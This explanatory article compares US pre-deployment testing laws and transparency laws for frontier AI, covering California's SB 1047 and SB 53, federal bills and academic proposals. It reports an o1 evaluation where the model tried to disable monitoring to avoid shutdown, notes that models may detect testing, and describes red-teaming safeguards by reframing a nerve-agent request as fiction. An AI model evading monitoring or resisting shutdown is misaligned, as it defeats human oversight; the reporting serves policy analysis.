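# Pre-deployment testing laws for frontier AI models, and how they differ from earlier transparency laws

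## What a testing law requires that a transparency law does not

A pre-deployment testing law requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them for severe risks, or let someone else do so, before anyone outside the company can use them. Under a transparency law, the same companies must publish how they manage those risks and report serious incidents, but their models don't have to meet a safety standard. So far, American states have mainly passed transparency laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act became law that December. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation.

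Some newer proposals go further than transparency laws by requiring testing. Some would have outside auditors or government staff check the tests, and a few would let an authority hold back or suspend a model. At the beginning of December 2026, the proposals in Congress were still bills, outlines or reported negotiations.

### Which models, and from what moment

Frontier models are general-purpose systems at the top of current capability. Statutes need a more precise definition, and most US texts use a threshold for the amount of computing. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any foundation model (one with broad training data, general outputs and many possible tasks) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training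 of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of California's threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that crossing it creates a legal duty to evaluate the model.

Legislators use the number of operations used in training because it is available early, even though it doesn't measure biological knowledge or hacking skill. Belfield notes that governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release, which is too late to decide whether the model needed scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer can estimate its computing needs while still drawing up its budget. The operators of computing facilities may also be able to confirm the figure from outside.

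Training compute becomes a less reliable measure of a model's capabilities over time. Better algorithms achieve the same capabilities with less training compute, developers have moved some of their computing from training a model to running it, and a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises a more basic objection, that capabilities are an imperfect guide to risk and training compute is an even less direct one. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold, if lawmakers use one at all, works best as an easily applied first filter for developers who may need a closer look. That role suits a testing law fairly well, because the law can use the operation count to determine who must test and the test itself to assess how dangerous the model is.

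Most US texts also filter by company size. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. In this debate, "targeted regulation" means binding safety duties limited to the largest developers and a short list of severe harms. A known weakness of the size filter is that a small firm can build a hugely influential model. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese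 company DeepSeek as proof, and the California legislature conceded in SB 53's findings that smaller developers might need further legislation later.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone the model mainly for evaluation does not count, so outsiders can test a model before it is deployed. Internal use is the developer's use of its own model, whether or not it later releases the model.

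Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may give them permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. A test required only by release day may therefore come after the riskiest period of use has begun. On Kwon and Casper's reading, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill of September 2025, has this gap because its enforcement applies only to systems released externally.

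### What testers look for

Tests before release cover three different things, and a good result on one says little about the others.

Dangerous capabilities are what a model can do when someone uses it to cause harm or leaves it to work alone. In biology, a tester might ask the model to find the error in a failed lab procedure for growing a virus, and compare its answer with an expert's. In cyber security, the tester might give it a program with a hidden flaw and see whether it can find the flaw and use it to break in. For autonomy, the tester might give the model a computer and a long task, offer no help, and record how far it gets.

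A model's own conduct means what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Bommasani and colleagues quote an early example from OpenAI's documentation of its o1 model. Testers gave o1 a goal in a scenario where it was monitored and where pursuing the goal appeared to lead to shutdown. In 5% of cases, the model tried to switch the monitoring off. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that such results showed any immediate danger, but they see them as a sign of how hard it may become to establish a model's true capabilities and keep it under human control.

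Safeguards are measures meant to prevent people from misusing a model's capabilities, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering content and restricting use. Testers evaluate them by acting as attackers. For example, a tester asks for instructions for making a nerve agent. When the model refuses, the tester tries again by presenting the request as fiction or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, and records how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards.

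A model with a dangerous capability may still be fit for release if its safeguards hold, so a tester needs the unrestricted version to measure the capability and the customer version to measure the safeguards. Safeguards on the public version do not reduce the risk from internal use if the company has removed them there. A statute that only requires a developer to "test the model" lets the developer choose which version to test and what to test for.

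### From publishing a policy to obeying an order

Legal duties on AI developers range from light to heavy. They differ in what the developer must do and in who carries the burden of proof, meaning who has to make the case and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

The lightest duty is to publish a policy. SB 53, which is law, requires a large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The state can enforce the framework, but the developer writes it and sets the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. Whoever alleges a breach must show that one occurred.

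A duty to publish test results gives outsiders evidence about a model. SB 53 includes this duty too, requiring developers to publish summaries no later than the day of deployment. The developer still picks the tests, and a bad result blocks release only if the developer's own framework requires it. Readers who suspect that a test was too easy have to make their case from a summary, possibly a redacted one.

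Under a minimum standard, someone other than the developer sets the pass mark, and the developer must show that its model meets it. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October 2026, an outline rather than a bill, takes this approach. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write risk-based standards, and independent audits would verify before release that developers meet the federal safeguards. The standard-setter, rather than the developer, then has the hard task of deciding what counts as a sufficient test. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2025 that the field still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation.

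An outside auditor can check whether a company did what its policy promised (a compliance audit) or judge whether the policy and the precautions are good enough (an adequacy assessment). A company with a weak policy could pass a compliance audit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill, provides for both, with a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) assessing adequacy. Either way, the developer must open its records to someone who may write an unfavourable report. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that one of the bill's two lead sponsors was reworking it.

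Government access lets the state assess a model itself instead of relying on the company's account or on an auditor the company pays. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes Senate talks in September about letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. The legislation was still being negotiated, and much of the detail was undecided. Access alone gives the agency information but no power to block a release, and the agency has to find any danger with whatever staff and time it has. The senators were also discussing a power to demand proof of reasonable precautions, which would shift more of the burden to the developer, though Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean.

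Under an approval requirement, a developer with inconclusive results has to wait, whereas under the lighter duties it can generally go ahead unless its own policy or a fixed standard forbids it. Belfield sketched an approval regime, which he called release gate regulation, in an academic proposal. Regulators would decide whether to authorise deployment on the basis of independent tests. If the tests did not show the model and its safeguards to be acceptably safe, regulators could demand further tests, stronger safeguards or more training. He would place a similar burden on developers before large training runs by requiring a "safety case", a structured argument that the activity is acceptably safe, which operators of nuclear power plants already have to make for their own activities.

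The last duty, obeying an order to stop, can apply to a model that is already in use. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A related House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain the means to shut their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

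A stop order is the most drastic of these powers, but an approval requirement demands more of a developer that cannot prove its model safe. If a company contests a stop order at a hearing, the secretary has to justify the order, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under an approval requirement, the company has to justify the release. If tests don't settle whether a model is dangerous, a regulator with approval power can withhold consent, while one with only a stop power may not have sufficient grounds to act. For novel models, whose test results are likely to be uncertain, this difference may matter more than the size of the penalties.

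### Four questions that "mandatory testing" runs together

People call most of these duties "mandatory testing", but the duties can differ in four ways: whether a test must take place, who carries it out, who sees the result, and what follows if the result is bad. A law can be strict about one of these and leave the rest open. For example, it could give a government laboratory full access to every new model without specifying what happens if the laboratory finds something alarming, or it could forbid the release of any model that fails a test but let the developer decide whether its own model passed. The table shows how each form of duty usually handles these four points, though a particular statute may combine several forms.

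| Duty | Must a test take place? | Who carries it out? | Who sees the result? | What follows from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | Only if the policy promises one | The developer, or someone it chooses | Nobody outside, unless the policy says so | Whatever the policy promises |
| Publish test results | Only as far as the policy promises | The developer, or someone it chooses | The public, usually in summary | Criticism, and whatever the policy promises |
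| Meet a minimum standard | Yes | The developer, unless the standard names someone else | Depends on the statute | Release would break the law |
| Submit to an outside audit | Only if the terms of the audit require one | The developer; the auditor checks the work or repeats it | The auditor, and often the regulator | A critical report and recommended corrections |
| Give the government access | If the agency chooses | The agency | The agency | Nothing automatic |
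| Wait for approval | In practice, yes | Whoever the authority accepts | The authority | No release |
| Obey an order to stop | No; an incident may be evidence enough | Anyone | The authority | Suspension or restriction |

US transparency laws mainly govern who sees the results of a developer's assessments. The public gets a summary of the assessments of a released model, and state officials get a summary that covers internal use. The laws largely let developers decide, in policies they write themselves, whether to test, whom to involve and what to do about a bad result.

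## The first testing bills and the California veto, 2023 to 2024

Before any state had passed a transparency law for frontier models, American politicians proposed requiring developers to test them. Two senators outlined a licensing system in September 2023. In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test a model before using or releasing it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. No testing mandate from these two years became law. President Biden ordered developers to report their test results, but the order lasted less than fifteen months.

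### Licences and test reports in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the academic case for licensing in July 2023. Its 24 authors worked at universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that a model can have dangerous capabilities its developer neither expected nor noticed, that nobody can reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is widely available, and that models spread quickly. These are all reasons to check a model early. As minimum standards, the paper proposed that developers assess dangerous capabilities and controllability before deployment, bring in outside experts, and use the results to decide whether and how to deploy.

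Governments could enforce such standards with fines or by requiring a licence. Under a deployment licence, much as in drug approval, a developer would have to show that it had met the safety standards before wide release. Anderljung and colleagues thought a licence for development might be needed too, because models can leak or be stolen before release and companies use them internally first. They cited as a precedent experimental aircraft, which in the United States need a special certificate even for test flights.

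The paper argues that licensing the systems of 2023 could have burdened developers out of proportion to the risk, and that the field still had no robust set of evaluations on which to base a licence. It also warns that rules written too early might lock in poor methods, and that an agency short of expertise might come to depend on the companies it regulated. Governments could usefully develop standards and collect information from developers straight away. The paper therefore supports licensing in principle but recommends something closer to a transparency law as the first step.

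On 8 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a framework for a US AI Act, which was an outline rather than a bill. The version published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body and obtain licences. To qualify, they would have had to maintain programmes for pre-deployment testing, risk management, data governance and incident reporting. The framework covered sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, which was already on the market, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It did not specify the tests, who would run them or what result would make a company lose its licence. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. In September 2025, the two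 senators introduced a bill that would make deployment conditional on federal safety criteria, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported.

Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, had legal force but required less. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", according to a summary by the bill-tracking site LegisTrack. The companies had to report on training, on who owned the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and on the results of red-teaming (structured attacks on a system to find its flaws). According to the definition reproduced by the think tank CNAS (2023), a dual-use foundation model was a large general-purpose model that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public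 health, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

The 10^26-operation figure appears in this order too, as an interim threshold in a provision on foreigners who rent American cloud computing to train models (Federal Register, 2023). The order also told the homeland security secretary to recommend how the government should oversee models that might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including any requirements for safety evaluations. But it did not make a model's release depend on the red-teaming results.

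President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among dozens of Biden-era measures and gives no reason specific to AI. CIO Dive reports that Trump called the reporting requirement overly burdensome and bad for innovation. He could end the requirement on his own because Congress had never put it into a statute.

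### What the final SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation counts by regulation, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

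The bill covered the same severe harms that SB 53 later addressed, with slightly different thresholds. It defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it; or other harm of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

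Some of the bill's duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and write a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure. The procedure had to address what might happen if someone modified the model, which under the bill's definition included removing its safeguards. A developer that tested the model only with its safeguards in place would therefore have had trouble complying.

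Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer would also have had to record its tests and results in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. "Using" the model meant using it for anything other than training, evaluation or complying with the law. A company that wanted its new model to write code for its own research would have had to test it first, so SB 1047 did not have the gap for internal use that Kwon and Casper found in the federal bill of 2025.

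The bill's central provision prohibited a developer from using a covered model or making it available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill set no number or test score for unreasonable risk. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have looked at the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how its precautions compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The last factor is important because it would have let common industry practice influence the legal standard.

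SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard. Developers would have assessed their own models and needed no official approval. A developer would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance, including the outcome of the assessment, no later than 30 days after the model's first use or release. A developer with inconclusive test results could still have used or released the model, but might have had to defend that decision in court.

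Every developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all copies and derivatives under the developer's control. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves. The protocol had to describe when the developer would shut a model down, and the developer had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill gave no agency the power to order a shutdown, although a court could presumably have ordered one by injunction.

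From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the audit report and give the attorney general the full version on request. The audit was formally a compliance check, but because the developer's duties included "reasonable care", the auditor would almost certainly have had to judge whether its precautions were good enough. The audit would not have had to take place before any particular release.

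The bill gave the attorney general the power to enforce it. Civil penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages, and could seek an injunction even before any harm had happened. Developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to customers.

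Much of the public argument was about earlier, stricter drafts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, shows that the bill already included safeguards for developers, duties for computing providers and a state body to oversee frontier models. Until August, that body was to be a new Frontier Model Division, and developers would have had to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. They would also have had to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, and the attorney general could have sought penalties before any harm occurred.

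Amendments in August removed the division and the threat of perjury, lowered the standard to reasonable care, and tied civil penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models remained, mainly to approve the thresholds, audit rules and guidance that the Government Operations Agency would write.

### The veto, and how far the objections fit the text

Opponents of the bill said that heavy-handed regulation would stifle AI development and drive companies out of California. Wiener answered that the bill's cost thresholds would exempt most smaller startups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). He preferred federal legislation but expected Congress to be slow. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that he also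 presented the bill as codifying commitments that large AI companies had already made. After the August amendments, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but that parts of it remained "concerning or ambiguous".

Wiener's point about startups is accurate for the bill's direct duties. A company spending $5 million to fine-tune someone else's model would not have become a developer under the bill. The bill might still have affected that company if the large developer had decided not to publish the model's weights. Before release, the large developer would have had to consider the risk from derivatives, including versions that strangers might cheaply fine-tune after downloading the weights. Defenders of open models had good reason to worry about this, even though the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled.

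The prediction that companies would leave is harder to reconcile with the bill's wording. SB 1047 defined a developer by whether it had trained a covered model and did not mention where the company was based, so moving the head office to Texas would not obviously have ended its obligations. The claim that the bill only codified existing promises is about half right. Large companies had promised to test their models and manage severe risks, but they had not agreed to let a court decide whether a release was unreasonably risky. The annual audits and civil penalties were also new.

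When Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, he accepted more of its premise than many of its opponents did. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that safety protocols had to be adopted, with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also said that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. His objections were to how the bill chose which models to regulate and to the evidence behind it.

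Newsom's main objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or worse, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He was right about the bill's coverage. The state agency could have lowered the operation count from 2027, but it could not have changed the $100 million minimum, so a cheap model trained on data about pathogens would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was. (The bill's whistleblower protection did extend to reports about smaller models, but only for people working for a developer of a covered model or for its contractors.) The objection supports a wider law, or a second one for specialised models. It is a weaker reason to leave the largest models untested, and Newsom did not say in his message what threshold he would have preferred. The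 bill used size to decide who had to test, not as proof of danger, and the tests were supposed to establish the risk.

Newsom also complained that the bill didn't consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied stringent standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. SB 1047 did regulate models rather than their uses, so a developer would have had to test the whole model even if most customers used it for everyday tasks such as writing emails. However, the prohibition applied only to an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so harmless functions would not have triggered it. The setting is also a poor guide to the risk of the harms covered by the bill, because someone seeking help with a nerve agent can ask an ordinary consumer chatbot.

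Both complaints reflected a demand for better evidence. Newsom wrote that a solution should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and he pointed to the risk guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was still developing. The bill's timetable gives his argument some support. Audits and civil penalties would have started in January 2026, but the state's guidance on preventing unreasonable risks was not due until January 2027. For up to a year, developers could have faced penalties under a standard the state had not yet explained, with only industry practice and any existing federal guidance to follow. However, the bill also required yearly updates to the thresholds, audit rules and guidance, which at least partly addressed his wish for a law that could adapt.

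Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger dismayed by the veto, wrote in his line-by-line reply, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That fairly describes the protocol, and California enacted roughly that part a year later. But it understates the prohibition on release, which would have applied even to a developer that had fully followed its own policy.

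Newsom announced that a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would analyze the risks of frontier models, but he did not replace the bill with another. The analysis became the report by Bommasani and colleagues.

### A federal office that could say no

On 19 December 2024, less than three months after the veto, US senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill, which grew out of a framework that four of them had published earlier that year, would have let the federal government refuse a deployment. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official, and authorised $50 million for its budget.

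The office would have overseen models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, accessible to users in the United States, and either general-purpose or designed for outputs in biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or cyber security. The inclusion of specialised models looks like a response to Newsom, but the small ones he had in mind would still have fallen below the operation threshold. There was no cost or revenue threshold. Deployment meant giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody, including by publishing the weights, so a company could have used a model internally without notifying the office.

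The bill would have let the office require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, which ruled out a mandatory test of whether a model might resist its developer's control. For each kind of threat, the office would first have set a baseline of what a person could do without a frontier model. If a determined student could already learn half the steps for making a toxin from library books, for example, a model would add to the baseline only if it supplied the missing steps.

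Developers would have run the evaluation themselves. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the sponsors' press release from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, calls the evaluation a "take-home test". The developer would submit the results with notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The reviewing office could then open a review, which it had to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. Reviewers would grade the results against a standard rubric and could ask for more material. The bill did not require them to review every model or repeat the developer's tests.

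If the office found that a model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks of the listed kinds to national security, it could prohibit deployment but had to explain why. The developer could appeal to the commerce secretary or ask for a second review, which the office had to grant and complete within another 90 days. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model carried up to ten years in prison, and other breaches could cost up to $1 million a day.

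This gave the office power to block a release, but it fell short of an approval requirement because the developer needed no licence and the office first had to make an adverse finding. The sponsors' press release refers to a "presumption of approval", a phrase that does not appear in the bill, and likens the process to that of CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. The bill does not expressly stop a developer from deploying during a review, although the commerce secretary could have settled the timing by regulation. Without such a rule, a company could have published a model's weights on day 10 of a 90-day review, and a prohibition on day 90 would not have undone the release.

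Romney, who was about to leave the Senate, called the bill a starting point for discussion with the incoming administration. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

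## The turn to disclosure in California and New York, 2025

California and New York both passed laws on frontier models in 2025, and both ended up with disclosure laws. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace the text. The replacement drops the prohibition and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

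### The reasoning in the California Report

Bommasani and colleagues, the academics whom Newsom commissioned after the veto, published a draft in March 2025 and their final report on 17 June. They took no position on any particular bill. They began with what the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave it no time to prepare.

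Their answer was to write laws that produce evidence. Developers would publish what they know about their models' risks, companies and users would report incidents, and outside researchers would be free to look for flaws. Legislators could then use this evidence to decide whether to regulate further. Such a law is useful even if the worst predictions turn out to be wrong, which probably explains much of its appeal in a state whose governor had just vetoed a stricter bill.

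Bommasani and colleagues thought lawmakers could act before people got hurt. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode, they pointed out, to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They worried more about evidence that companies hold and the public never sees. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and oil companies had insights into climate change that they did not fully share with policymakers. Bommasani and colleagues did not accuse AI developers of the same motives, but they found the developers secretive. On the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose, the average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about how developers reduce those risks.

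Disclosure requirements also seemed to demand little extra work, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. And they could probably survive a First Amendment challenge, since US courts are more likely to uphold compelled disclosures that are purely factual and not unduly burdensome.

Meanwhile, the evidence of danger was getting stronger. By June 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a virology test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These findings did not push the group towards a testing mandate. Bommasani and colleagues cited the immaturity of evaluation methods and new evidence that models can often tell when someone is testing them, in which case a test may understate the danger. A legislature that required models to pass a test in 2025 would have been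 relying on weak tests. Disclosure has the same problem, since weak tests also make the published results less reliable.

They therefore wanted developers to disclose how a test was done as well as what it found. People may take any pre-deployment test as an assurance of safety. To judge an outside evaluation, readers need to know how long the evaluator had the model, how much access it had, whether the developer paid, and whether the evaluator was free to publish. An evaluator with two days and a chat window may truthfully report finding nothing alarming, and so may one with two months and the unrestricted model. Readers who don't know these terms can't tell how much either report is worth.

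Bommasani and colleagues also did not think that disclosure by developers would be sufficient, because developers can disclose only what they know. Outside evaluators are more numerous and more varied than a company's own staff, and they can be independent of its commercial interests. But companies' terms of service often prohibited safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor" to protect it. The report used the slogan "trust but verify" to mean accepting that developers know their technology best while having someone else check their claims.

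### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 turned part of this advice into law. It was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sorts developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. A large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates.

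Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. For smaller companies, the report covers only basic information: the release date, languages and types of output, intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. These companies must also report critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers.

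Large developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that covers ten subjects listed in the statute. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions against that risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

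A large developer's transparency report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies have little reason to publish before the day of deployment, so outsiders will usually see the results when customers get the model. Bommasani and colleagues had asked for much more than the extent of outside involvement. A company could report that an outside firm had tested the model for biological risk without mentioning how long the firm had access, what it was paid or whether it was bound by a confidentiality clause.

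Developers can include the report in the system card, a technical document they usually publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cyber security, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The provision is one of the law's more ambitious because the summaries can cover models that nobody outside the company has seen. But the law requires a summary of "any assessment", so what the office learns depends on what the company has decided to assess.

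Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer would not have to report that a foreign government had stolen a model's weights if the government had not yet used them. The only incident that counts before any harm has occurred is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

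The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

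These rules fix a problem that Bommasani and colleagues had identified. An employee who reports that her company ignored its own safety policy may have no legal protection, because ignoring a policy isn't necessarily illegal. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to breach its framework, so a covered employee can report the breach safely. Late amendments excluded contractors, including outside red-teamers and auditors, from this protection, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the almost final bill.

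Under SB 53, only large developers face civil penalties, and only the attorney general can seek them. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. SB 1047's penalties could have been many times larger, but they required actual harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 allows a penalty for failing to publish a required document.

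### What SB 53 says about testing

No provision of SB 53 requires a developer to test a model. The law requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" assessments. One of the ten subjects is "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. Another is reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the precautions when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The statute does not specify any test that a developer must run, any level of capability that counts as dangerous, or any result that bars release.

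The California bill deliberately sets no particular standards for the disclosures, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as "very light-touch." Developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. On the committee's reading, a company could satisfy the item on outside assessors by stating that it doesn't use any.

The law's force comes from the duty to comply with the framework. Suppose company A promises to test the unrestricted model on problems in growing viruses before every release, and to hold the model back if it beats the average expert. If A skips the test, or releases a model that beat the expert, it breaks California law. Company B instead promises to assess biological risk by methods it considers appropriate and to take the results into account. B could release the same model after a day of informal testing,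 and the attorney general would struggle to find a violation.

A's precise promise therefore exposes it to penalties that B's vague one avoids, which gives cautious companies a reason to be vague. Publication partly offsets this incentive, because customers, journalists and competitors can compare the two documents. Bommasani and colleagues hoped that disclosure, combined with outside verification, would produce a "race to the top". That requires companies with vague frameworks to lose business or reputation because of them, and few customers are likely to read the frameworks.

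Developers can also change their promises. On a literal reading of the statute, A could raise its threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework up to 30 days later. The attorney general might argue that A had to follow the published version until it published another, but the statute is unclear on this point.

### The audits that dropped out

Earlier drafts of SB 53 did more to verify developers' claims. In a previous analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version that required annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Later amendments removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took assessments of internal models out of the public reports.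 The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, even though Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against generic thresholds based on the developer rather than the model.

The concessions helped politically. The state Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, while SB 1047 had divided it. Anthropic, which had found parts of SB 1047 concerning, supported the new bill outright. In a letter that the committee reproduced, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also wrote that many frontier developers already followed the practices the bill would require. If so, the law would require little new safety work from them and would mainly stop them from dropping those practices. Anthropic saw value in this because competition could otherwise tempt developers to cut back.

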